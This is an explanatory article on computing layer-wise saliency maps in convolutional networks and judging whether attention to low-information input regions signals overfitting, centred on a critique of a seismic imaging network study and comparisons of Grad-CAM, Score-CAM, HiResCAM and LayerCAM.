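# Neural networks that attend to uninformative parts of their inputs: finding the layer where it starts and judging whether it is overfitting to noise

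## Background: layers, saliency maps and overfitting

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model for data laid out on a grid, most often images. In the 1990s, engineers were already using them to read handwritten characters. In *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, Dumoulin and Visin (2016) trace the current popularity of these networks to 2012, when a deep convolutional network beat the best earlier methods on ImageNet, a large test of photograph classification.

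A network of this kind can score well on test data and still look odd on inspection. A common inspection tool is the saliency map, an image that scores each input location by its supposed importance to the network's output. Sometimes the high scores fall on a part of the input that should be irrelevant to the answer, such as an empty corner or a patch of faint noise. An investigator then wants to know which layer the emphasis starts in, and whether it means the network has fitted noise in its training data.

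### What a convolutional layer computes

The network is a stack of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters (or kernels), which are small grids of numbers called weights. The layer places a filter over one patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the value underneath, and writes the sum of the products into one cell of a new grid. Then it slides the filter along and repeats.

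*Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives a small example. The input is a 3-by-3 grid holding the numbers 0 to 8, and the filter is a 2-by-2 grid holding 0, 1, 2 and 3. The top-left patch contains 0, 1, 3 and 4, so the first output cell is 0×0 + 1×1 + 2×3 + 3×4 = 19. The other three positions give 25, 37 and 43.

The output grid is the filter's activation map (many texts say "feature map"). It shows where in the input the filter's pattern occurs. A filter with the two weights 1 and −1 gives zero wherever horizontal neighbours are equal and a nonzero value at a vertical edge. Training finds such filters, so nobody has to design them. The textbook's example starts from random weights and reaches roughly 1.04 and −0.93 after ten rounds of adjustment. A real layer has dozens of filters, each producing its own map, and the next layer's filters run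 over all the maps together. Between layers, a simple function usually sets negative values to zero. Many networks end in a fully connected layer, which gives every cell of every map its own weight.

Activation maps tend to shrink with depth. A filter has to fit inside its input, so a filter of width k has only i − k + 1 positions on an input of width i, unless the designer pads the input with a border of zeros. Pooling layers shrink the maps much faster. They slide a window over each map and keep one number per window, usually the largest value (max pooling) or the average. Dumoulin and Visin give a formula that covers all these cases. With p zeros of padding on each side and a step of s cells between positions (the stride), the output width is (i + 2p − k)/s, rounded down, plus 1.

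Successive convolution and pooling layers shrink the maps further. Crocker, Kumar and Cox (2023) trained seismic imaging networks in *Using explainability to design physics-aware CNNs for solving subsurface inverse problems*. In one of them, the input measures 400 by 76 cells. The maps measure 398 by 74 after the first convolution, 132 by 74 after the first pooling step, and 11 by 5 after the fifth and last convolution.

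As the maps shrink, each cell depends on more of the input. The receptive field of a cell is the patch of the input that can affect it. In the textbook's example, each output cell has a receptive field of four input cells, and applying a second 2-by-2 filter to that output would produce a single cell that depends on all nine input cells. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the general rule that each layer widens the field by its filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers before it. By this rule, a cell in the seismic network's first map has a receptive field of 3 by 3, and a cell in the fifth has one of 125 by 39, about a third of the input's height and half its width.

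To overlay an 11-by-5 map from a deep layer on a 400-by-76 input, software stretches the map until each cell covers a block of about 36 by 15 pixels. But the value in that cell may depend on an area nearly nine times as large as the block. A bright corner in a deep map is therefore weak evidence about the corner pixels themselves.

### What a saliency map shows

The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes two broad ways to make a saliency map. Perturbation methods alter parts of the image and record how the prediction changes. Gradient methods calculate how fast the output would change if each pixel's value changed slightly. Both give each location a score, and a high score is easy to read as "the network used this part", but the chapter acknowledges that there is no ground truth to compare the scores with.

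A saliency map of the input alone can pick out influential regions, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that it does not reveal how the model represents pixels and uses them across layers. This is why researchers are interested in layer-wise saliency maps, where each layer has its own map, computed from that layer's activations and enlarged to the size of the input. Enlarging the maps also affects how they look. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the highlighted areas look smoother at deeper layers, as one would expect of maps enlarged from smaller grids.

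People often use one saliency map to answer three questions: where a layer is active, what the output is sensitive to, and what the prediction depends on. The answers can be very different, as in a made-up network with three input pixels, a, b and c. Its first layer copies the pixels, and its output is 5b + min(c, 1), so a has no effect. For an image with a = 10, b = 0 and c = 10, the output is 1.

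| Pixel | Activity in the first layer | Sensitivity (change in output per small unit of change in the pixel) | Dependence (change in output when the pixel goes to zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | none |
| b | 0 | 5 | none |
| c | 10 | 0 | falls by 1 |

Pixel a is highly active but irrelevant. Pixel b contributes nothing to this prediction, although a small change to it would change the output sharply. The whole output comes from pixel c, but a gradient map would score it zero because c is already so large that a small change to it has no effect.

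A popular compromise is to multiply sensitivity by the pixel's value. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) uses this product to approximate a pixel's contribution to the output, rather than the output's sensitivity to the pixel. In the toy network, the product is zero for all three pixels, so it also misses c. The last column has a drawback too, because its values depend on what replaces each pixel. For example, setting b to 1 instead of 0 would raise the output by 5.

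The same split appears in networks that perform real tasks. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. Because they knew the equations, they could derive physical reference answers both for methods that measure sensitivity and for methods that divide the output among the inputs. The reference answers for the two kinds of method differed, so there was no single true explanation for the methods to approximate.

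Raw activity is the worst guide of the three. *Saliency Maps* points out that an average of a layer's activation maps mixes information about every possible answer, so it cannot explain any one of them. Most methods for layer-wise maps therefore weight each activation map by an estimate of its effect on the output.

### Low-information regions

A low-information region is a part of the input that contains little or no information about the target, as judged by prior knowledge or a test. The black margin around a handwritten digit is the clearest example, because a pixel that is black in every image cannot help distinguish a 3 from an 8.

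The border of a photograph can carry information about the class, even though photographers tend to put their subject near the middle. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) looked for small sets of pixels that were enough, on their own, for a network to classify an ImageNet picture, and found that they often lay at the image's border. Subsets of about 10 percent of the pixels were meaningless to a human viewer but carried statistically valid signals about the class. The definition allows for a test because prior knowledge can wrongly suggest that a region is uninformative.

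A third case, from geophysics, is the seismic dispersion image, which plots the power of waves travelling along the ground at each combination of frequency and speed. The power gathers along a bright ridge, and engineers use the ridge's shape to work out the stiffness of the soil and rock below. Crocker and colleagues regard the low-power areas away from the ridge as holding little useful information, a judgement based on physics and ordinary surveying practice. This is a good reason to be suspicious when a saliency map highlights those areas, but it doesn't prove that they hold no useful information.

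### Overfitting, and what the usual test misses

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its training error, a measure of how wrong its outputs are, averaged over the training set. Deep classifiers can usually fit every training example perfectly, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning*, so low training error alone doesn't show that a network will do well on new examples. Practitioners therefore keep some examples out of training and compute the same average on those. This held-out error estimates the network's average error on new examples from the same source.

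In conventional overfitting, held-out error is well above training error. Noise memorisation, where a network uses random detail to fit its training labels, produces this gap. Suppose a network has learned to label one training photograph "dog" because of a speck of sensor noise. The speck will not appear in the held-out photographs, so the rule lowers training error but not held-out error. However, the size of the gap does not measure harm. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* observes that the best deep networks often do far better on training data than on held-out data, and that people usually care about the held-out error itself.

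Comparing training and held-out performance to detect overfitting assumes that the examples in both sets are independent draws from the same distribution. In practice, people shuffle one pool of data and split it. Any quirk of the pool then appears in both sets, and a network that exploits it will do well on both.

In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing on pictures without it, because it had learned to use location instead of shape. Geirhos and colleagues call a feature like this a shortcut, since it works on held-out data that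 resembles the training set but fails on other data. They distinguish shortcuts from overfitting features, which fail even on the held-out data.

They add that a convolutional network could not take this particular shortcut. A convolutional filter does respond the same way wherever its pattern appears, but in many practical designs this protection is only partial, because a fully connected layer at the end weights each position separately and so lets the network use location again.

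In a more realistic experiment, reported in *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs after stamping a translucent watermark on 80 percent of the dog pictures and 20 percent of the cat pictures. They measured AUROC, the chance that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks scored 0.92 on held-out pictures with the same watermark pattern, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on such balanced pictures scored about 0.89 in both conditions. Choosing between the two kinds of network by their held-out scores on the first set of pictures would therefore have favored the kind that does worse when the watermark is uninformative.

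Good forecasts also don't guarantee that a network's sensitivities and attributions match the physics. In the Lorenz-63 network of Higgs and colleagues, which captured 99.99 percent of the variance in its test data, both could depart most from the physics where the forecasts were best.

Out-of-distribution data, meaning data drawn from a different source or under different conditions than the training data, exposed the stars-and-moons network and the watermark networks. For example, Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did surprisingly badly on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images, because it had learned to recognise hospitals, partly from a metal token visible on the scans. An out-of-distribution test detects a rule only if the test data break it. Varying the size of the stars and moons would make a network that counts white pixels fail, but might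 not affect one that uses location. Clark and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they removed the watermark altogether and the score of their misled networks fell only to 0.86. Someone who suspects a particular region of the input therefore has an advantage, because they know what to vary.

### The order of work

An investigation of a suspicious region runs through seven steps.

1. Compute a saliency map at each convolutional layer.
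2. Mark the low-information region on the input, on grounds that owe nothing to the maps.
3. Locate the first layer at which the region gets more emphasis than comparable regions do.
4. Check the map. Clark and colleagues found that five common methods highlighted the watermark even in networks whose training pictures had none, so a bright region may reflect the test image more than anything the network learned.
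5. Test reliance, the degree to which the prediction changes when the region's content changes.
6. Judge the cause. Noise memorisation is one candidate and a shortcut is another. A network may also have a sound reason to use a region that says nothing about the target, if the region helps it to subtract noise from somewhere else.
7. Test the network on new data in which the region's content, or its link to the target, differs from the training set.

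## A seismic imaging network that turned to noise at its third layer

Crocker and colleagues used saliency maps to choose the design of their seismic imaging networks, as well as to inspect the results. They recommended a two-layer network over five-layer ones that made smaller errors, because the deeper networks' maps highlighted faint corners of the input. They published the study in *Computers and Geotechnics* in July 2023, after a first version in November 2022.

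### From hammer blows to a picture of the ground

Before building on a site, engineers want to know how stiff the soil is and how deep the rock lies. They can find out cheaply by striking the ground with a sledgehammer and recording the waves with a row of sensors. Low-frequency surface waves reach deeper than high-frequency ones, so the speed at each frequency reflects the stiffness at a different range of depths. These speeds appear as a bright ridge in a dispersion image.

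Engineers usually infer the ground's structure from the ridge by guessing a set of layers, calculating the ridge those layers would produce, and adjusting the guess until the two ridges match. The method is slow, different guesses can fit equally well, and the usual calculation assumes flat layers. A trained network produces a two-dimensional picture directly, without the guessing.

Crocker and colleagues' networks take in a dispersion image of 400 speeds (50 to 1,250 metres per second) by 76 frequencies (5 to 80 hertz). They output a 24-by-48 image of shear-wave velocity, a measure of stiffness, with one pixel for each square metre of a vertical slice through the ground.

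All the data was simulated. A program generated 100,000 slices of ground with soil over an uneven rock surface. For each slice, Crocker and colleagues simulated two seconds of waves from a hammer-like pulse, recorded by 48 sensors one metre apart, and converted the recordings into a dispersion image. They used 80,000 image pairs for training, setting aside a fifth of these to monitor progress, and 20,000 for testing.

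They expected the ridge to be the best guide to the ground, since it shows how surface waves travelled. The ridge also changes little when the sensors or the source move, so a network that relied on it should be useful with different equipment.

They measured accuracy in two ways. The mean absolute percentage error is the average gap between predicted and true velocity, as a percentage of the true velocity. The structural similarity index runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the predicted image has a pattern closer to the true one, so it is more sensitive than the percentage error to the shape of the boundary between soil and rock.

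### Three design choices

The first design choice was how to turn activation maps into a picture of the ground. Both candidates began with five convolutional layers using 3-by-3 filters. One then built up the output through a series of enlarging layers, called transpose convolutions, while the other used a single fully connected (dense) layer. The dense design had the lower error, at 8.5 percent against 11.3 percent.

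Crocker and colleagues then made saliency maps with two methods, Score-CAM and Deep SHAP. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first, which weights activation maps by their effect on the output. Deep SHAP divides the difference between an output and a reference output among the input pixels. For an example image, the Score-CAM map of the transpose-convolution network highlighted the bottom right corner and a large area away from the ridge. The dense network's map left most of that area dark but highlighted both bottom corners. The Deep SHAP maps also favored the dense network, which was the more accurate of the two.

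The second choice was the filter shape. A 3-by-1 filter covers three neighbouring speeds at a single frequency, while a 3-by-3 filter also mixes three frequencies. Crocker and colleagues tried 3-by-1 filters in the first three layers, hoping to preserve the information at each frequency until later layers combined it. The error barely changed, at 8.8 percent. The new network's map, averaged over all five layers, separated the ridge from its surroundings better but still highlighted both bottom corners.

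To choose the number of layers, the researchers made a Score-CAM map at each convolutional layer of both five-layer networks. The maps of the first two layers followed the ridge. At the third layer, both networks' maps also highlighted the bottom right corner, and at the fourth, the 3-by-3 network's map also highlighted the bottom left. By the fifth layer, both maps highlighted low-power areas, and the 3-by-3 network's map highlighted more of them.

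Error on the images set aside to monitor training gave no sign of conventional overfitting in either network. Crocker and colleagues still believed that the emphasis on faint areas indicated "a type of network overfit", and that five layers made the networks too complex.

They therefore kept only two convolutional layers, with a larger pooling window between them and the same kind of dense layer at the end. The averaged map of the two-layer 3-by-1 network covered nearly the whole ridge and left the corners dark. The 3-by-3 network's map was less convincing because it did not clearly separate the ridge from the rest of the image.

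| Network | Percentage error | Structural similarity | Parameters, calculated from the published layer sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, transpose convolution | 11.3 | 0.54 | 0.3 million |
| Five layers, 3-by-3 filters, dense | 8.5 | 0.65 | 8.4 million |
| Five layers, 3-by-1 filters, dense | 8.8 | 0.65 | 8.3 million |
| Two layers, 3-by-3 filters, dense | 11.2 | 0.58 | 105 million |
| Two layers, 3-by-1 filters, dense | 12.1 | 0.57 | 120 million |

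### Why they chose the least accurate network

Crocker and colleagues recommended the two-layer 3-by-1 network, although it had the largest percentage error of the five. They argued that a network can learn incorrect physics that becomes apparent only when conditions change. They expected a network that relied on the ridge to be more robust and to make more trustworthy predictions.

They considered the loss of accuracy small and called the recommended network's accuracy "comparable" in the abstract. That description is generous, because the network's error is 38 percent higher than that of the five-layer network with the same filters. Its error is also slightly higher than that of the transpose-convolution network they had rejected, although its structural similarity is slightly better.

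With this recommendation, Crocker and colleagues warned that shallow networks are typically sensitive to noisy inputs. For use in the field, they advised adding layers that remove noise or adding noise to the training images. They also said they were not trying to make the network work in geological conditions outside the training data. Their case for robustness therefore depends on the expectation that a network with good maps will be robust, which they did not test on out-of-distribution data.

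### Descriptive accuracy and agreement with physics

Crocker and colleagues describe their choice as a trade-off between predictive accuracy and descriptive accuracy, terms from *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019). Predictive accuracy is how well a model captures the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation method, such as a saliency map, captures what the model has learned.

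In the seismic study, Crocker and colleagues judge descriptive accuracy by whether the map follows the ridge. Murdoch and colleagues use the term for a different property, how accurately the map describes the network. Suppose a network bases its predictions on the bottom right corner. A map that highlights the corner would have high descriptive accuracy in Murdoch and colleagues' sense, but Crocker and colleagues would give it a low score. They would give a high score to a misleading map that showed the same network following the ridge.

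The two meanings coincide only if the map is faithful to the network, and agreement with physics cannot show that it is. Sanchez and Yu (2026) separate the two meanings in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*. Yu was also an author of the 2019 paper. Their framework first requires an interpretation to reflect the system's internal logic, and separately requires review by domain experts. They recommend that the experts work blind and also see negative controls, such as randomly chosen results. Crocker and colleagues describe no such safeguards for judging their maps.

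Their maps support only the narrower claim that the two-layer network's map agrees better with expert expectations. They don't show whether its predictions also depend more on the ridge.

### Does the emphasis amount to overfitting?

The published layer-wise maps all come from one training image. Crocker and colleagues say other images gave similar results, but they do not report how many they examined or what share of each map fell in the corners. Sanchez and Yu complain that researchers often validate interpretation methods on only a handful of very specific examples. Using a training image is a further limitation, because maps of held-out images could have helped to show whether the emphasis on the corners was limited to examples the network had already seen.

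Calling the faint areas of the dispersion images "noise" could also mislead. They came from the same simulated waves as the ridge, so their values depend on the simulated ground. Crocker and colleagues describe no step that added random measurement noise to the images, and suggest it only as a future improvement.

Each dispersion image is also scaled so that its peak power is the same at every frequency. A faint pixel's value is therefore its power relative to the ridge at that frequency. That value could carry information about the ridge even if the pixel is far from it.

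Some of the variation in the faint areas would still be useless for the task. For example, the simulations placed the water table at a random depth, which affects the speed of compression waves, and hence the recordings, but not the shear-wave velocity in the target image. A network could in principle memorise the effects of such details in its training images, but its error should then be lower on those images than on others, and Crocker and colleagues saw no sign of that. A pattern that recurs throughout the simulated data would fit their results better, whether it is real information about the ground or a quirk of the simulation.

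It is hard to tell by looking whether the bottom right corner is informative. On the usual axes, with speed increasing upward and frequency to the right, this corner holds slow, high-frequency waves, which have the shortest wavelengths. Abbas, Vantassel and colleagues (2022) note in *A Frequency-Velocity CNN for Developing Near-Surface 2D Vs Images* that a row of sensors can reliably measure only wavelengths of at least twice the sensor spacing. If the sensors are one metre apart, the shortest reliable wavelength is two metres, so at 80 hertz any speed below 160 metres per second is suspect.

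Suspect pixels can still contain information. Sensors one metre apart record the same readings for a wave with 0.4 cycles per metre as for one with 1.4. A real 80-hertz wave travelling at 200 metres per second has 0.4 cycles per metre, so it should also appear at about 57 metres per second, just inside the lower edge of the image. If so, the extreme corner would hold a displaced copy of part of the ridge. Any such copy would occupy very few pixels, and Crocker and colleagues describe the corner as low-power, but inspecting the raw values would show whether the copy is there.

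The fall in accuracy also counts against the overfitting explanation. If the last three layers had mainly fitted noise, removing them should have left the error on test images about the same or reduced it. Instead, the error rose by about a third in both designs. The removed layers evidently helped with the test images, perhaps by extracting more information from the ridge, the corners, or both.

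The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because removing the layers also changed the pooling and greatly enlarged the dense layer. A cleaner test would keep the five-layer network and alter only the corners of its input. Repeated training runs would also help, because Crocker and colleagues report one accuracy figure per design and don't say how much it varies.

*Explainable AI for microseismic event detection* (2025) describes a detector of small earthquakes that combines a network's output with a score computed from explanations of that output. On 9,000 recordings, adding the score raised F1, a measure that penalises both missed events and false alarms, from 0.97 to 0.98. The gain is small, but it is evidence that the explanations contained information useful for prediction. In the study by Crocker and colleagues, by contrast, the preferred explanation came with worse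 predictions on the only data they tested.

### The shallow network has more parameters

Crocker and colleagues attribute the highlighted corners to excessive complexity, and they removed layers to fix the problem. But a network with fewer layers can have more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of this network's parameters are in the dense layer, which has a separate weight for every combination of an input cell and one of the 24 × 48 = 1,152 output pixels.

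In the five-layer dense networks, the last convolutional layer produces 128 maps of 11 by 5 cells, or 7,040 cells. The dense layer therefore has 7,040 × 1,152 weights, about 8.1 million. The five convolutional layers together have only about 250,000.

The recommended two-layer network shrinks its maps much less before they reach the dense layer. Its last convolutional layer produces 32 maps of 130 by 25 cells, or 104,000 cells, so the dense layer has 104,000 × 1,152 weights, about 120 million. The two convolutional layers together have about 3,200 parameters. The network has about 14 times as many parameters as the five-layer network it replaced.

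This can be reconciled with the study's report that a change in pooling cut the parameters from about 350 million to 100 million and the training time from 26 hours to 10. Those figures fit a comparison between two versions of the two-layer design. With the original 3-by-1 pooling window, a two-layer network would have had 345 to 364 million weights in its dense layer, depending on the filter shape. The larger window reduced this to 105 to 120 million. No five-layer network in the study had close to 350 million parameters.

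The parameter count matters for an argument about overfitting because it affects how easily a network could memorise its training set. In the recommended network, each output pixel has 104,000 weights of its own in the dense layer, more than the 80,000 training images. In principle, that layer alone could fit arbitrary values for every training image, provided the images produced sufficiently different activations. The five-layer networks have only 7,040 such weights per output pixel, so the recommended network is simpler only in its depth. However, parameter counts are a crude guide to how a network behaves after training, and Crocker and colleagues saw no conventional overfitting in the two-layer networks either.

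The transpose-convolution network also weakens the case for a link between size and emphasis on faint areas. It has the fewest parameters of the five, about 0.3 million, but its map highlighted a large area away from the ridge. Depth fits the pattern better, since this network has the most layers. However, the two-layer 3-by-3 network's map was blurred, so removing layers is not enough to produce a clean map.

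Another problem with comparing deep and shallow networks by their averaged maps is that the average covers five layers for a deep network and two for a shallow one. In the deep networks, the maps from the first two layers also followed the ridge, and the corners appeared only from the third layer on, so a two-layer average leaves out the depths where they appeared. But the shallow network's dense layer receives the corner cells directly and has 1,152 separate weights for each of them. A fairer comparison would compare the two networks' second layers, then measure how much each network's predictions change when the corners change.

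### The five-layer design on a real site

The five-layer 3-by-1 design had already been tested outside its training conditions. Abbas and colleagues, including the later study's three authors, had used a network with the same sequence of layers and filter sizes. They trained it separately, on somewhat different simulated ground, and its error on ordinary test images was 6.0 percent. They did not publish saliency maps for it, so we don't know whether it also highlighted the corners.

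The researchers tested the network on real recordings from Hornsby Bend, a site in Austin, Texas. Sledgehammer blows produced the waves, and 24 sensors two metres apart recorded them, whereas the training simulations had used 48 sensors one metre apart. The network placed the top of the rock at about 12 to 14 metres, and boreholes drilled after the prediction found shale at about 13.5 metres. The predicted image also reproduced an increase in stiffness between two kinds of soil, although the training data had only a single soil layer over rock.

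The design succeeded here, although Crocker and colleagues later judged it too complex. Given the order of events, the prediction could not have been tuned to the boreholes. The result shows that the design can work on field data, but it comes from a single site, with stiff soil over rock much like the training data. It does not show whether a two-layer network would have done better or worse there.

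Abbas and colleagues also changed the simulated equipment, using about 5,000 test slices for each variation. The error barely changed with sensors two metres apart (6.0 percent) or a different kind of source pulse (5.9 percent). It rose to 9.9 percent with sensors three metres apart and 24.0 percent at four metres, where the spacing created a false bright trend at high frequencies that was absent from the training images.

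Moving the source from 5 to 20 metres from the first sensor doubled the error, to 12.7 percent. Low-frequency waves appear slower than they are when measured close to the source. Every training image came from a source at 5 metres, so the network had learned to associate this distortion with the correct ground. When the source was farther away, the distortion was weaker, and the network predicted ground that was too stiff at depth. The distortion affects the low-frequency end of the ridge, the part of the image that the network was supposed to use, so even a saliency map that followed the ridge perfectly would not have revealed this failure.

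## Computing a saliency map at each layer

Many saliency methods score the pixels of the input. To apply one at a hidden layer, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*) treat the layers up to that one as preprocessing and run the method on the remaining layers, whose input is a stack of activation maps. This gives a small map, which they enlarge to the size of the image by interpolation. Repeating this at every convolutional layer produces a saliency map for each.

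A saliency map at the last convolutional layer explains only the few operations that follow it, while a map at the first layer has to explain almost the whole network. Rao and colleagues point out that explaining a few operations is much easier, so a method can look better just because people usually apply it late in the network.

In the formulas below, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of activation map k in cell (i, j) of the chosen layer. The gradient gₖ(i, j) is the rate at which the output changes with that value. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. One forward pass (running the network on the image) gives all the activations, and one backward pass (working back from the output) gives all the gradients.

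Computing the gradients requires a single-number output. In a classifier, this is usually the score for one class, but *Grad-CAM* (2016) notes that any differentiable activation can be used. For a network that outputs an image, an investigator can use one output pixel or the average of several. In the seismic networks, for example, using the average of the bottom row would show which parts of the dispersion image affect the predicted stiffness at the greatest depth.

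### One weight for each activation map

Grad-CAM gives each activation map a weight equal to its average gradient, then adds up the weighted maps:

wₖ = average of gₖ(i, j) over all cells

Grad-CAM(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j) )

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), which works only if the network averages each final activation map and passes the averages to one fully connected layer. In such a network, every cell of a map has the same influence on the output, so a single weight per map is exact. In other networks, a single weight can be badly wrong. If the gradient is 1 in the left half of a map and −1 in the right half, the average is zero and Grad-CAM ignores the map, although both halves affect the output.

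The seismic study made its layer-wise maps with Score-CAM, which estimates each activation map's weight without gradients. To motivate the method, Wang and colleagues give an example in which the activation map with the largest Grad-CAM weight raised the class score least when used to mask the image. Their procedure has six steps.

1. Run the network on the image and keep the activation maps of the chosen layer.
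2. Enlarge each map to the size of the input and rescale its values to run from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply the input by each rescaled map, so that only the areas where the map is high stay visible.
4. Run the network on each masked input and record the output score, minus the score for a baseline input.
5. Turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.
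6. Multiply each activation map by its weight, add up the results and apply ReLU.

The baseline in step 4 has no effect on the final map, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The weights are also always positive, so no activation map can lower a location's saliency.

Wang and colleagues tested the maps on 2,000 ImageNet pictures by using each map to hide half the pixels. The probability of the class fell by an average of 31.5 percent with Score-CAM and 47.8 percent with Grad-CAM. This test favours Score-CAM because its weights also come from masking the input and rerunning the network.

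The masking makes Score-CAM slow. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, lists heavy computation and coarse maps among its drawbacks. The five-layer seismic networks have 32, 32, 64, 128 and 128 filters, so a full set of Score-CAM maps for one image takes 384 masked runs. Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass for all five layers.

### Score-CAM with an image as output

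In a classifier, a higher score means more support for a class. Crocker and colleagues adapted Score-CAM for image outputs by assigning a class to each output pixel. Each masked input then yields 1,152 scores, so producing a single map for the whole picture requires combining them.

A higher predicted velocity in the seismic output means stiffer ground, not a better prediction. If the score is that velocity, a mask that preserves the evidence for soft ground gets a low weight, however useful that evidence is. One can instead score each masked input by how closely its output matches the full image's output.

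Multiplying the bright ridge by zero also changes the input a great deal, but doing the same to a faint corner hardly changes it. If an activation map is high only in that corner, its mask leaves a nearly blank picture, and the map's weight then reflects how the network responds to an input unlike anything in its training set.

The softmax in step 5 can make the map less informative by flattening the weights. Wang and colleagues recommend using class probabilities as scores, because raw scores for "cat" also highlighted a dog in the same picture. But two probabilities differ by at most 1, so after the softmax no weight can be more than about 2.7 times another. The result is close to a plain average of the activation maps, which shows where the layer is active more than what the network uses. A softmax would cause the same problem in the seismic maps, because Crocker and colleagues scaled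 the target velocities to between 0 and 1.

They preferred Score-CAM to Grad-CAM because averaging the gradients can make Grad-CAM highlight irrelevant areas. Score-CAM avoids gradients but, like Grad-CAM, applies a single weight to each activation map. Suppose a filter in the third layer responds to both the ridge and the bottom right corner, and later layers use only its response to the ridge. Masking the input with the filter's map keeps the ridge visible, so the map could get a high weight, and Score-CAM would then highlight the corner along with the ridge. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) found that both methods can highlight parts of a picture that a specially masked network cannot use.

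### A separate weight for each location

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, skip the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

HiResCAM(i, j) = Σₖ gₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

This method multiplies each activation in a hidden layer by its gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that activation. Researchers usually apply the same calculation to the input, and some call it "linear approximation" or "input times gradient".

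LayerCAM, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, developed to produce reliable maps at different layers, also works cell by cell but discards negative gradients:

LayerCAM(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ ReLU(gₖ(i, j)) · Aₖ(i, j) )

*VR-FuseNet* (2025) applies it to a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, where small details matter and a map from the last layer alone would be too coarse.

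A made-up layer with two 2-by-2 activation maps shows how the methods differ. The gradients of the first map are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and those of the second are −3, 3, 4 and 0. Both sets average 1, so Grad-CAM gives both maps a weight of 1 and adds their activations.

| Cell | Map 1: activation, gradient | Map 2: activation, gradient | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1, 4 | 1, −3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
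| Top right | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Bottom left | 0, 0 | 0, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 4, 0 | 0, 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM makes the bottom right cell the brightest, although its gradient is zero in both maps. HiResCAM and LayerCAM leave it dark. If the rest of the network is a single fully connected layer with these gradients as its weights, the output is 4 − 3 + 6 = 7, plus a constant. Setting the bottom right activation to zero would then not change the output.

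The HiResCAM values also add up to 7, but the LayerCAM values do not because LayerCAM leaves out negative effects. For example, the top left cell raises the output by 4 through one map and lowers it by 3 through the other, and LayerCAM counts only the increase. A low-information region could therefore look bright in a LayerCAM map even if its positive and negative effects cancel.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact in this sense at the last convolutional layer of any network that ends in one fully connected layer. The gradients there are the weights of the final layer, so each product is a term in the sum that produces the output. They don't prove this for earlier layers, where the gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

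The dense seismic networks have this structure, so an investigator could calculate exactly how much each cell of the last activation maps adds to each predicted velocity, assuming that no further function is applied to the dense layer's output. This would replace the uncertain Score-CAM weights at the last layer of both the five-layer and the two-layer networks. It would be better to keep the negative totals, which ReLU normally removes for classifiers, because evidence for soft ground matters as much as evidence for stiff ground when predicting a velocity. The calculation would still not identify which pixels within a cell's large receptive field were responsible, or show what happened at the third layer.

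### Why Grad-CAM works poorly at early layers

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, tested saliency methods layer by layer on photographs with labelled objects, counting how often the brightest point of a map fell on the right object. On ResNet50, a 50-layer network, Grad-CAM scored 90.3 percent at its best layer, the last convolutional one. At most other layers, it did worse than always pointing at the centre of the picture, which scored 69.6 percent.

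They attribute the failure to averaging the gradients. Filters in early layers respond to simple patterns, such as edges, that occur in many kinds of object. If an image contains a dog and a cat, an edge filter's activation map is bright on both, so the map alone cannot show which animal matters for the class "cat". The gradients could distinguish the two locations, but Grad-CAM replaces them with one average for the whole map.

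Rao and colleagues found a similar pattern on composite pictures, each made from four photographs in a 2-by-2 grid. They measured the share of each saliency map's positive total that fell on the photograph of the chosen class. Score-CAM, Grad-CAM and two related methods that use one weight per feature map all scored higher at the last layer than at earlier ones. LayerCAM was the only activation-based method that did not follow this pattern. *Bagging Regional Classification Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) also reports noisier Grad-CAM maps in the first two of four groups of layers.

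The known weakness affects early maps most, so it does not readily explain why the corners in the seismic study first appeared at the third layer. But it does make the early maps weaker evidence that the network relies on the ridge. Filters in the first layers act on small patches of the input, and many respond most strongly where the input is bright, so a weighted sum of their activation maps can follow the ridge even if the network does not rely on it. Some of the apparent shift to the corners could therefore be a change from maps that trace the input to maps that reflect more processing.

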